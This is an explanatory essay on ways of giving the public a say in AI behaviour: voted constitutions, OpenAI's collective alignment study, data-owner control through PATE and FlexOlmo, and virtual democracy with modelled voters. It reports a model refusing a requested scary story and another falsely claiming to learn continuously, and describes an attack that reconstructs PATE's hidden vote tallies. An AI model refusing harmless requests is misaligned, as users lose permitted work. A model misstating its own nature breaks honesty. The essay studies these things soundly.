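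Blair and colleagues propose treating every statement on the ballot as a possible dividing line, instead of relying on a single division into groups. They measure how well a given statement does among both the supporters and the opponents of each dividing statement, then average the results. One version is equivalent to adding up how often each pair of people who support a statement disagree about everything else. In tests on real votes, these measures were much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's score. That would matter in an exercise where most people never saw most of the statements.

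### From statements to a trained model

Three people independently merged overlapping statements, then settled their differences by consensus. The team reworded the results as instructions for comparing two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The final public constitution had 75 principles, and about half of its concepts also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's concentrated on behaviour to avoid.

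Constitutional AI turns such a list into behaviour in three steps:

1. A model answers prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, then criticises and rewrites its answers using the principles. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers.
2. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts. For each pair, a model receives a principle from the list and picks the answer that fits it better.
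3. Developers use these choices, together with people's choices about which answers are more helpful, for ordinary preference training.

The third step pools judgments made under different principles, so the principles take the role of voters. When the principles conflict, the reward model combines the judgments in a way that nobody voted on. The public also had no influence over the helpfulness comparisons, which came from Anthropic's existing data.

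Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and a second on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows show Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, based on 500 human comparisons per pair of models. The 22-point gap in harmlessness means raters would pick the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time, and it was barely statistically significant.

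The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility. Only one model was trained on each list, so it is hard to know how much of the difference another run would reproduce. On a test of political opinions, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group, from very liberal to very conservative. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion.

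These results are encouraging because the public's principles did no measurable damage to the model's abilities. They are much weaker evidence that the model behaved as the voters wanted, because no test measured whether it followed the principles.

### OpenAI's consultations

OpenAI also began experimenting with public input in 2023, when it gave ten teams $100,000 grants to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In early 2025, it described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed how its models behaved. The collective alignment study followed that August. Participants ranked answers instead of voting on principles, so OpenAI had to work out what their choices and explanations implied for its written rules, the Model Spec.

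About a third of the participants lived in the United States and the rest in 18 other countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. All had to be able to read English. OpenAI looked for amendments in two ways. In the first, which was automated, a reasoning model compared the participants' rankings with those derived from the Spec, proposed changes, and kept the ones that narrowed the gap. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported those changes. The researcher recognised that participants would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version missed. But a researcher can't read every response once many more people take part.

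One of the changes OpenAI adopted concerned political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the wording before and after. The old text allowed persuasive political content in general, unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows political content written for a broad or unspecified audience, with the same exception, and adds that this applies regardless of the politician, party or campaign involved. The change clarifies the existing policy.

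Participants had the most influence when they asked for small changes, and OpenAI did not adopt two bigger ones that they favoured. Many wanted the chatbot to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI judged the risk of mass political targeting too high. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* commits the company to preventing the use of its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. A large share of participants also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had better safeguards. The company had a reasonable argument for caution, because participants had judged answers one at a time and had not been asked to consider the effects of millions of people being able to get the same answer.

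The study also collected criteria for a good answer to each prompt, which participants rated from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts. To score an answer, they add up the criteria it meets, weighting each one by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. This is an unusual voting rule, in which a criterion that one person writes and rates at 10 counts as much as one that 16 people rate at 5 on average.

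In a follow-up, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, an individual participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores agreed with the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. Hitzig and colleagues built that ranking by averaging each answer's position, which amounts to a Borda count. The criteria therefore predict the group's preferences better than an individual's, as one would expect when people disagree.

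Asking people to judge answers works only if the answers differ in ways people care about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduces a dataset from Meta, reports that models' candidate answers are often too similar to reveal the main differences in people's values. Training methods learned those differences much better when a model was prompted to give deliberately varied answers. The researchers used this approach to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries. OpenAI had taken a similar precaution by generating answers from several viewpoints.

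### What gets lost between the vote and the model

The statements that Huang and colleagues left out included one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The two opinion groups disagreed about them, so neither statement scored highly enough. The public constitution therefore doesn't settle whether the individual or the collective comes first, and the model's answers on that question depend on its other training. Most of the statements were far less contentious. On the median statement, the share who agreed and the share who disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that public input could transcend partisan divides, but some principles, such as that an AI should be kind, are easy to agree on. Selecting for agreement also leaves out the disputes for which people most need a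 voting rule.

The same thing happened in *CoVal*, which includes a shorter list of up to four compatible criteria per prompt. One prompt came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Some participants wanted the chatbot to state a clear moral objection, and others wanted a neutral tone without scolding. The short list for this prompt includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that these lists often reflect the dominant views among the participants.

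Rewording statements as principles can change what people voted for. One statement on the ballot was "The AI should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity." In the constitution, this became an instruction to choose whichever answer is less likely to provide such information. That replaced a ban with a comparison, so one answer still wins when both contain doubtful claims. Merging duplicates also discarded evidence of what people cared about most, because six statements about avoiding harm became three and the researchers gave popular principles no extra weight.

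Another principle favours the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model with the public constitution declined, while the other model wrote one. People who supported the principle presumably didn't object to scary stories that users request. OpenAI's study had a similar weakness, since the company never asked participants whether its proposed amendments matched what they had meant. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) instead explores having the public set the goals and experts supply the rules for reaching them. Voters wouldn't have to deal with technical wording, but the experts could still misunderstand the goals.

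Huang and colleagues asked both models whether they could learn new things. The model with Anthropic's constitution correctly answered that its knowledge came from training and didn't change. The public model replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to learn continuously. One of its principles favours responses that indicate learning and improvement, which conflicts here with several others that require truthfulness. The model seems to have followed the first. The voters could not say which should take priority, and Huang and colleagues concede that they left such trade-offs to the model.

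A model may follow one principle closely and another hardly at all. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model said no and explained the evidence. When asked whether climate change is real, it first said that it didn't make judgments about that, then reported an overwhelming scientific consensus that it is. The same principles about facts and objectivity apply to both questions. Two of the researchers wrote the test prompts to bring out differences between the models, so these examples show that such failures happen but not how often.

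*C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet measured how far a model trained this way follows each principle in its constitution. *SpecEval* (2025) provides some evidence from an audit of 16 commercial models against their developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, averaging 84% on Anthropic's constitution. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but scored lower on some important ones, including the rule against political manipulation. Newer models have since replaced both. An average can hide a poor score on the one principle voters fought over, so anyone running a public vote would need to test each principle separately and publish the results.

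### Voting once and applying the result many times

Despite these losses, written principles have a large advantage when AI systems act quickly. An agent that acts every five seconds would take more than 34,000 actions during a 48-hour vote like the one on Inclusive.AI. With principles, people vote once, before training, and the model then applies the result to every action without waiting for anybody. The work of holding the vote also stays the same however many decisions the model makes.

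The drawback is that the model has to interpret the principles, and some give it almost no guidance. Under the public constitution, the model should prefer the response that is "most acceptable", is "most worthwhile" or has "the most good qualities". Two voters could agree with all three principles and want opposite answers to the police question. OpenAI faced the same difficulty with a much more detailed document. It found that the rankings its reasoning model derived from the Spec could vary with the choice of underlying model, because the text allows several readings. If so, a company could change what a principle means in practice by upgrading its model, without changing the text people had voted on.

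More specific principles leave less room for interpretation. *C3AI* cites earlier work in which a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to make a model relatively harmless, while specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour. But a specific principle covers only the situations its writers thought of, and a list that covered every situation would be too long for anyone to vote on. Huang and colleagues suggest asking people to judge particular cases as well. This would show the model how voters apply a principle, although the model would still have to extend their judgments to new cases.

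Some cases are new because the technology has changed. In 2023, the moderators removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a chatbot had no way to report anything, but an agent with email access can send a report. Suppose such an agent finds evidence of fraud while sorting a user's files. Under the public constitution, it should be as law-abiding as possible and also invade privacy as little as possible. The vote did not establish which principle takes priority, and the agent may decide within seconds whether to report the fraud by email.

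## Giving data owners a vote on each output

With written principles, the public votes once and the model interprets the result in every later case. Attribution-based control is a proposal to give outsiders a say in each output, through the data behind it. The fullest case for it is OpenMined's *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, a 2025 position paper. OpenMined is a non-profit that builds software for computing on private data. Andrew Trask, its executive director, and Lacey Strahm set out two requirements in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*:

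- Data owners control which specific predictions their data supports.
- Users control which data sources contribute to the predictions they receive.

A prediction can be as small as the next fragment of text in a chatbot's answer. A hospital might let its records inform answers to doctors but not to insurers, and a doctor might accept answers based only on hospital records and peer-reviewed journals.

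An owner who hands over data today supports every output the model will ever produce. The only alternative, which most owners choose, is to support none of them. Trask and Strahm estimate that the world has digitised 180 zettabytes of data, about a billion times as much as the largest AI training set they found. Much of it is probably useless for training, so that ratio is a poor guide to how much AI would improve, but owners of useful data do have bargaining power.

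### Why ordinary training mixes the sources

One obstacle is copying. Once an owner has given a developer a copy of some data, the developer decides what happens to it. The other is addition. Training adds up small adjustments from a huge number of examples, all to the same weights. OpenMined illustrates the problem with two sums:

1 + 6 = 7

2 + 5 = 7

When 1 and 6 are added, someone who sees only the 7 can't tell which numbers went into it, so they can't take out the 6 if its owner objects. Writing the numbers side by side, as "1, 6", keeps them separate. OpenMined wants AI systems to keep numbers separate more often and add them less.

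The comparison slightly overstates the problem, because a developer who kept the original data could retrain the model without the 6. Retraining for every objection would be far too expensive, but researchers can estimate the result. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) describes methods that score each training example and use the scores to predict how a model would behave if trained on different data. OpenMined considers such tracing unsolved. Even with an accurate estimate, owners would only learn how much influence they had and could not withdraw it. They would also depend on the developer's cooperation, because tracing is largely feasible only if the developer discloses enough about the model, according to *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025).

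### A vote among separately trained models

The clearest example of a vote between data sources is PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, designed it to protect the privacy of training data. It works as follows:

1. Each source trains its own model, called a teacher, on its own data.
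2. Every teacher votes on the right label for a new input.
3. The system counts the votes for each label and adds random noise to each count.
4. It releases only the label with the highest noisy count.

This is plurality voting with noise, so nobody has to learn the voting rule from examples. The system releases the label j that maximises nⱼ + noiseⱼ, where nⱼ is the number of teachers that voted for j.

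Suppose 100 hospitals have each trained a teacher model to read chest scans. On one scan, 60 teachers vote for "pneumonia" and 40 for "healthy". The system adds random noise to each count, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 votes. If the two draws are −12 and +5, the noisy counts are 48 and 45, and the system releases only the answer "pneumonia", not the counts. Other draws can make "healthy" win, but over many draws "pneumonia" wins 76% of the time.

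The noise hides each hospital's influence. Without it, one teacher could decide a close vote, and a change in the result might reveal something about that hospital's patients. With it, one teacher switching sides in the 60–40 vote lowers the chance of "pneumonia" only from 76% to 74%. Differential privacy is the formal version of this protection. For any single record in the training data and any set of results S, it requires that

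P(result in S with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S without it) + δ

and that the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure.

Every answer uses up some privacy, so the teachers can answer only a limited number of questions before the noise makes their answers useless. Papernot and colleagues therefore had the teachers label some public examples, then trained a new model, the student, on those labels. The student can answer any number of questions without further loss of privacy. Their student classified handwritten digits with 98.0% accuracy. Its ε was 2.04, so one record could make any result at most about 7.7 times as likely, apart from the allowance δ. OpenMined cites 98.5% for a later version, compared with 99.2% without privacy protection.

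OpenMined presents PATE as evidence that attribution-based control is feasible, but the student model weakens that argument. Training mixes the teachers' votes into one set of weights, so a hospital that objects to one of the student's outputs can't withdraw its vote. Keeping the teachers in use would let hospitals withdraw until the privacy budget ran out, but a single withdrawal would have little effect. If one of the 60 hospitals that voted for "pneumonia" pulled out, the chance of that answer would fall from 76% to 75%. PATE protects privacy by limiting how much any single source can affect the output, and this also limits each source's control.

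*Private Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Noisy Labels* (2022) describes a version that answers only when the teachers strongly agree. This reduces privacy loss, because one vote hardly affects a lopsided result. It also leaves contested questions unanswered, much as Polis's scoring kept contested statements out of the public constitution.

### Recovering the secret tally

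*In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) showed that users can reconstruct PATE's secret vote tally by asking the same question many times, because the teachers vote the same way each time and only the noise changes. In the hospital example, an attacker who sees "pneumonia" win 76% of the time can calculate that it leads by about 20 votes. If it won 99.8% of the time, the lead would be about 80 votes, or 90 to 10.

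More noise can make the attack easier. If the noise had a standard deviation of 5 votes instead of 20, a 90–10 tally would give the same answer almost every time, and the attacker would learn only that the lead was large.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on tallies from 250 teachers. On average, their reconstructions miscounted 11% of the votes on handwritten digits and 5% of those on photographed house numbers, and the attack stayed within the usual privacy budget. As a defence, the system could store its answers and return the same one when an input is repeated, but an attacker could get round that by changing the input slightly each time.

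A leaked vote tally can reveal private information about the person a question is about, because models tend to disagree more about people from groups that are rare in their training data. Wang and colleagues trained 250 models to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, without any information about education. They then guessed that a person had a PhD whenever fewer than 75% of the models agreed. In a test group where half the people had PhDs, 75% of those they flagged had one. In the full dataset, where only about 1% of people had PhDs, the same method would be right about roughly 3% of the people it flagged. That is weak evidence about any individual, but someone could still use it to discriminate. The attack doesn't break the formal privacy guarantee, which covers only people in the training data.

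### Models with removable parts

Retrieval keeps sources separate by storing documents in a database outside the model. The model looks up relevant passages and uses them to write its answer. OpenMined cites RETRO, a retrieval model with 7.5 billion weights that matched the performance of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. An owner can block a document for certain questions, and a user can limit the search to chosen sources. But blocking a document doesn't remove anything the model learned from it during training, and the model's weights still come from mixed data.

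A mixture-of-experts model makes some of the weights removable too. It contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each fragment of text. Developers usually train all the experts together. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, instead let each data owner train one separately:

1. Developers train a model on public data and freeze its weights.
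2. Each owner copies part of this model and trains the copy on private data, alongside the frozen original so that the two learn to work together.
3. The owner also trains a list of numbers that represents the subject of the data, which the router uses to decide when to pick that expert.
4. Developers combine the experts without seeing anyone's private data.

FlexOlmo still adds the chosen experts' results together, but only while producing an output. It stores the experts separately, so anyone running the model can remove one without retraining the rest. The table shows average scores on 24 tests for models that used public web text, mathematics, code and educational text.

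| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public web text only | 36.9 |
| Best earlier method of merging separate models | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Experts trained together on all the data | 51.5 |

Shi and colleagues report that FlexOlmo improves on the public model by 41%, but these averages rise by only 30%. The model in the last row also used about twice as much computation, so the 3.7-point gap isn't due only to separate training. With eight data sources and more tests, FlexOlmo scored 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Removing the news expert made FlexOlmo worse at writing news and had little effect on anything else.

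An expert can also leak some of its training data. Shi and colleagues gave FlexOlmo the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, with ten attempts at each. It reproduced the next passage almost exactly for 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen the data. They recommend that owners of sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy.

*FlexMoRE* (2026) extends the design to compact experts that work alongside full-size ones. That could help if thousands of owners each wanted their own.

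### Three hypotheses still to test

Trask and Strahm call attribution-based control "an achievable present reality". OpenMined also argues that existing techniques are enough, but its paper lists three hypotheses that need testing:

- **General separability:** neural networks can use privacy filters to separate common knowledge, such as grammar, from information specific to one source.
- **Source-specific separability:** developers can divide the source-specific part of a model by source, so that each owner controls a share.
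- **Source-specific synthesisability:** a model can efficiently combine the parts that come from different sources.

FlexOlmo is good small-scale evidence for the last two. But its eight datasets didn't overlap and mostly covered different subjects, while real data owners often hold the same information. If two newspapers print the same agency report, removing the expert trained on one newspaper doesn't remove the story from the model.

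FlexOlmo doesn't test general separability, because the researchers decided in advance which data to treat as common. They put all the public web text into one expert, so the people who wrote that text have no separate control over it. Those people probably far outnumber the owners of private datasets.

### A veto for those who hold data

Attribution-based control, like written principles, could keep up with an AI agent because software would apply a data owner's rule, such as allowing doctors but not insurers to use the data, to every request.

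Enforcing the rule is harder. Whoever runs FlexOlmo has a copy of every expert and can ignore the owners' wishes. OpenMined therefore proposes that each owner keep their part of the model on a server they control, with encryption protecting both the data and the questions. This could be slow, because FlexOlmo uses its experts at each of 32 layers for every fragment of text. If each exchange over the network took 50 milliseconds, every fragment would take at least 1.6 seconds. Retrieval would need far fewer exchanges. Trask and Strahm compare the overhead of privacy technology to that of HTTPS, which encrypts ordinary web traffic. That seems optimistic, since computing on encrypted data has usually been much slower than ordinary computing.

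A more basic objection is that the wrong people may get the vote. OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* promises "continuous public consent and representation", but the consent comes from those who hold data, not from everyone an output affects. A bank with millions of loan records could decide which lending models to support, while the applicants those models reject would have no say. The customers described in the records would have no say either, unless the bank asked them. Trask and Strahm also want owners to earn money each time their data is useful, as musicians earn royalties. Owners would then have a reason to approve uses that harm other people.

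Withdrawing data is also a weaker power than choosing how a model behaves. A newspaper that disliked the chatbot's answer to the police question could withdraw its crime reporting. That might make the figures in answer C less reliable, but it wouldn't make the chatbot give both sides, as in answer B, or stop it from arguing for one side, as in answer A. Similarly, users can choose which sources an answer relies on, but someone who picks only sources they agree with may get a more one-sided answer.

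A veto is most useful when only a few people hold dangerous data. OpenMined mentions biological datasets that could be misused. If a handful of laboratories held the only data that could help someone make a virus more dangerous, they could refuse to support any request for such help, however the user worded it. But they would all have to refuse, because one laboratory's data might be enough.

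## Predicting how people would vote

People who own no data get no veto under attribution-based control, but they can still answer questions about what an AI system should do. Virtual democracy turns those answers into votes on later decisions. Software builds a model of each person, and the model casts a predicted vote in that person's place whenever a decision comes up:

1. Each person compares pairs of options in a few dozen example cases.
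2. Software fits a model to that person's choices.
3. When a new case arises, every model ranks the options.
4. A voting rule combines the rankings into a decision.

Virtual democracy uses machine learning to produce the ballots, whereas deep voting uses it to count them.

The simplest kind of model gives each feature of an option a weight. Suppose a charity can send donated food to one of two pantries, and a volunteer's answers suggest that each minute of driving subtracts 1 point and each percentage point of local poverty adds 2. A pantry 10 minutes away in an area with 10% poverty scores −10 + 20 = 10. A pantry 30 minutes away in an area with 25% poverty scores −30 + 50 = 20, so the model ranks it higher. The software picks the weights that make the volunteer's recorded choices most probable. Preference training works similarly, but it usually fits one set of scores to everybody's choices.

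### An average of 1.3 million voters

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad et al., 2017) applied this idea to self-driving cars. The data came from Moral Machine, a website where people choose which of two groups a car with failed brakes should spare. The dataset contains 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. The researchers described each outcome with 23 features, including whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many belonged to each of 20 types, such as "elderly man" or "female doctor".

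A car in an emergency can't run 1.3 million models, so the researchers averaged everyone's weights in advance. The car would score each outcome with the average weights and choose the one with the highest score. They proved that this choice would be a winner under plurality, Borda, Copeland and many other voting rules if those rules were applied to the rankings the averaged model produces.

Averaging is itself a way of combining votes, so it doesn't remove the problem of choosing a voting rule. Suppose two people's models score option A one point above B, and a third person's model scores B five points above A. A wins a vote by two to one, but B's average score is one point higher. In this kind of model, larger weights mean more consistent choices, so people whose choices seem more consistent count for more in the average. With 14 answers and 23 weights per person, some of that apparent consistency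 will be due to chance.

The researchers first tested the method on simulated voters whose true preferences they knew. With 20 voters and five options, models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter produced the right Borda winner 84.3% of the time. With 100 comparisons, they did so 92.4% of the time. On the Moral Machine data, the averaged model agreed with a Borda count of the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. Those last two figures measure only how closely the averaged model matches the individual models. Nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted in the test cases, so the researchers couldn't check the individual models' predictions against real votes.

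*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes averaging as a common approach to virtual democracy. Its experiment on the Moral Machine data instead fitted a separate model to each country and had the models vote. This preserves disagreements between countries but still hides those within them.

### A food charity's virtual voters

With fewer voters and more time, a system can model each person separately. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, built such a system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes on surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to place over 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

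The study had 23 participants, counting one couple as a single participant: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Each spent about an hour going through 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and choosing one from each pair. The recipients differed in travel time, poverty, size, time since the last donation and a few other features. Participants who continued then wrote their own scoring rule by assigning points to the features. Thirteen later answered another 50 to 100 questions to update the models fitted to their choices.

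Fifteen people compared their fitted model with their own handwritten rule, without labels, and ten picked the fitted model as representing them better. Among the 14 people with full results, the fitted models predicted an average of 83% of choices on 50 new pairs, and the handwritten rules predicted 78%. Accuracy varied widely between people. The fitted model was right 94% of the time for one food pantry worker but only 56%, little better than chance, for a volunteer whose own rule was right 80% of the time.

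When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients and the Borda count combines the rankings. All but one of the participants thought some groups should have more say than others. On average, they gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The three staff members therefore each got about 15 out of every 100 votes. The people who eat the food had no models, and the researchers relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent their interests.

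The system takes about five seconds to make its recommendations. It shows a dispatcher the top twelve, with the Borda score of each and its average rank within each group. The dispatcher makes the final choice, and nearly all the participants liked having a person in charge. One staff member pointed out that a computer would never know that a certain organisation loves peaches and bakes peach pies.

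### Which voting rules survive bad predictions

Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count partly because of a theorem about prediction errors. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, looked for voting rules that usually give the same result on predicted rankings as on true ones. They assumed that the probability of a predicted ranking is proportional to

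φ^d

where d is the number of pairs that the prediction puts in the wrong order and φ is a number between 0 and 1. A higher φ means worse predictions. Under this assumption, a model is much more likely to swap two neighbouring options than two that are far apart.

Suppose 55 in every 100 people rank four answers A-B-C-D and the other 45 rank them B-C-D-A. A is the Condorcet winner, because it beats every other answer by 55 to 45. Suppose also that the models swap any two neighbours 10% of the time. Among the 55, A and B are neighbours, so about five or six of the predictions wrongly put B ahead. Among the 45, B is first and A is last, so the models almost never reverse them. That leaves 49.7 predicted votes in every 100 for A over B. In a large enough electorate, B will almost certainly beat A in the predicted vote, and the Copeland rule will pick B instead of A.

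The Borda count elects B either way. B leads A by 80 points per 100 voters on the true rankings, and swapping two adjacent options in a ranking changes each one's score by only one point. Kahng and colleagues proved that, if two options' average Borda scores are far enough apart, the probability of reversing their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also proved that rules like Copeland, which follow majority preferences whenever those form a consistent ranking, lack this guarantee. Under these rules, in some profiles with clear majorities, the wrong result becomes more likely as the number of voters grows.

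They then simulated 100 voters ranking 40 options. When voters broadly agreed and the models swapped neighbouring options up to 23% of the time, the Borda count never reversed a pair. With worse predictions, it mainly reversed pairs with similar scores.

This is a good reason to use the Borda count with predicted votes, but only for someone who would accept its result with real votes. The 55 people who prefer A would still have reason to object. The proof also assumes that errors in predicting one person's vote are independent of errors in predicting another's.

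### Language models as voters' representatives

A model with 23 weights can't judge a paragraph of text. A language model can read what people have written about their views and predict what they would think of a statement that didn't exist when they wrote it. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use this ability to summarise public opinion in a short list of statements, called a slate. With 100 people and five statements, it works roughly as follows:

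1. People describe their views in their own words.
2. A language model writes a statement that at least 20 of them would rate as highly as possible.
3. It predicts everyone's rating of the statement. The process assigns the statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings and sets them aside.
4. It repeats this with the remaining 80 people, then 60, until everyone has a statement.

Fish and colleagues proved that the result satisfies an axiom they call balanced justified representation. Suppose a group of at least 20 people would all rate some statement at least 4 out of 5. Then at least one of them must be assigned a statement they rate 4 or higher. The same must hold for every such group, every rating and every possible statement, including those nobody has thought of.

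The guarantee helps minorities because a fifth of the population can't all be ignored. But it doesn't protect every member of such a group. In a group of 20, 19 members could dislike their assigned statements without violating the axiom, and a group of only 19 is guaranteed nothing.

In a trial, 100 US residents wrote about abortion policy, and the process produced five statements. The researchers asked a new sample of 100 people to rate the statements, then matched each statement to 20 people. Of the 100 people, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. These people rated the statements themselves, so the result doesn't depend on predictions.

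The theorem, however, assumes that the language model predicts every rating perfectly and always writes the best possible statement. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), extends the guarantees to statements that are only approximately the best and to slates with a limit on their total length. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes generative social choice as the only method of its kind so far with verifiable guarantees of representation.

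An earlier use of the method produced five statements about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. A developer can learn what people think from such a slate, but a chatbot can't follow all the statements if they conflict. Fish and colleagues contrast their work with systems designed to find one statement the whole group can accept. One such system, by Tessler and colleagues, uses a voting rule to choose between candidate statements, and participants preferred the results to statements by human mediators.

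### A proposal for fund shareholders

Mutual funds hold shares on behalf of millions of investors, and fund managers usually cast the votes attached to those shares. Some managers now let investors choose from a menu of voting policies, but only 2% of those eligible signed up for a pilot at Vanguard, a large fund company. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose giving every investor a language model that votes for them. They have not yet tested the idea.

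Investors would answer multiple-choice and open questions about their values, and the model would estimate the probability that each of them supports a proposal. The fund's overall support would be

v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₙpₙ

where vᵢ is investor i's share of the money in the fund and pᵢ is the estimated probability that the investor would vote yes.

Fulay and colleagues leave open whether to round each probability to a yes or a no before calculating support, and this can change the result. Suppose one investor owns 60% of a fund and has a 40% probability of supporting a proposal. Two others own 30% and 10%, and each has a 90% probability of supporting it. Without rounding, the formula gives 24% + 27% + 9% = 60% support. With rounding, the largest investor counts as a no, and support falls to 40%. If the fund votes all its shares with the majority, it votes yes without rounding and no with it.

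Shareholders normally vote in proportion to their money, which would be a poor model for governing AI. But the proposal's attempt to represent people who don't have time to vote is still relevant to AI. Most small investors have almost no influence now, so even a mediocre representative could give them more.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists distinguish delegates, who vote as people say they want, from trustees, who vote as they judge best for those people. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, telling the voters of Bristol that a representative owed them independent judgment. Fulay and colleagues suggest that AI representatives could eventually predict how investors would vote if the investors had time to study each proposal, which would make the AI representatives more like trustees.

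Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles. They used a language model to invent 100 varied American voters, then had four models vote for them on policies. Experts largely agreed on some of the policies, such as vaccination and cutting carbon emissions, and disagreed on others, such as the minimum wage. As a delegate, a model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how much the person would benefit from each result in the short and long term. One version combined the estimates like this:

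benefit = α × short-term benefit + (1 − α) × long-term benefit

Suppose a carbon tax would give someone a benefit of 30 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and rejecting it would give 50 and 45. If α is 0.8, the tax scores 38 and rejecting it scores 49, so the trustee votes no. If α is 0.2, the tax scores 62 and rejecting it scores 46, so the trustee votes yes. Whoever sets α can therefore decide the vote even though the person's benefits stay the same.

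Trustees that gave most weight to the long term agreed with experts more often. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from an average of 75% to nearly 100%. But on contested policies, they also moved towards the models' own default positions, which leaned liberal. The table shows how often votes on these policies matched those defaults.

| Invented voters | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
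| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The trustees may have been right about some of these people's interests, but the experiment couldn't check this because the people didn't exist. The four models are also old. Still, a Republican would have reason to distrust a representative that agrees with the model on 19% of contested votes at first, but on 62% once it considers that person's own good. A delegate is safer on questions of value, though the case for a trustee is better on questions of fact, such as whether a policy would achieve what the voter wants.

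### People whom the models predict badly

Average accuracy can hide poor representation of a minority. Suppose models predict votes correctly 95% of the time for nine tenths of the population and 55% of the time for the remaining tenth. The average accuracy is 91%, but predictions for the smaller group are little better than chance.

In their shareholder proposal, Fulay and colleagues cite evidence that language models can predict the responses of majority groups better than those of minorities, and sometimes produce caricatures. A model that gets only someone's age, race and party must rely mostly on what is typical of such people. In another study they cite, long interviews made predictions of individuals' survey answers more accurate and less biased. But interviews take time, so people with the least spare time may end up with the worst representatives.

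Pooling data has a similar drawback. Noothigattu and colleagues report that later work predicted Moral Machine choices better by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution. This fills gaps in one person's answers with information from other people's. It helps most people but pulls unusual people towards the average, and someone whose views really are unusual may need to give many more answers to overcome that.

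Predicting a crowd is also easier than predicting its members, as Hitzig and colleagues' scores for chatbot answers showed. Those scores didn't model individuals, so a personal model might predict them better. But an accurate forecast of the total doesn't prove that each person's model represents them faithfully.

### When the models make the same mistakes

If all that matters is the total, individual errors might seem harmless because they cancel out. This is a version of an argument that Condorcet made in 1785. As *Aggregating Information by Voting* explains, it concerns a large number of people who independently judge which of two options is better. Suppose eleven independent voters are each right 70% of the time. The probability that at least six are right is

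sum of C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11 − k), for k from 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of eleven. The answer is about 92%. But if the eleven are copies of one model and make identical errors, they all vote the same way every time, and the majority is right only 70% of the time. A million copies would do no better.

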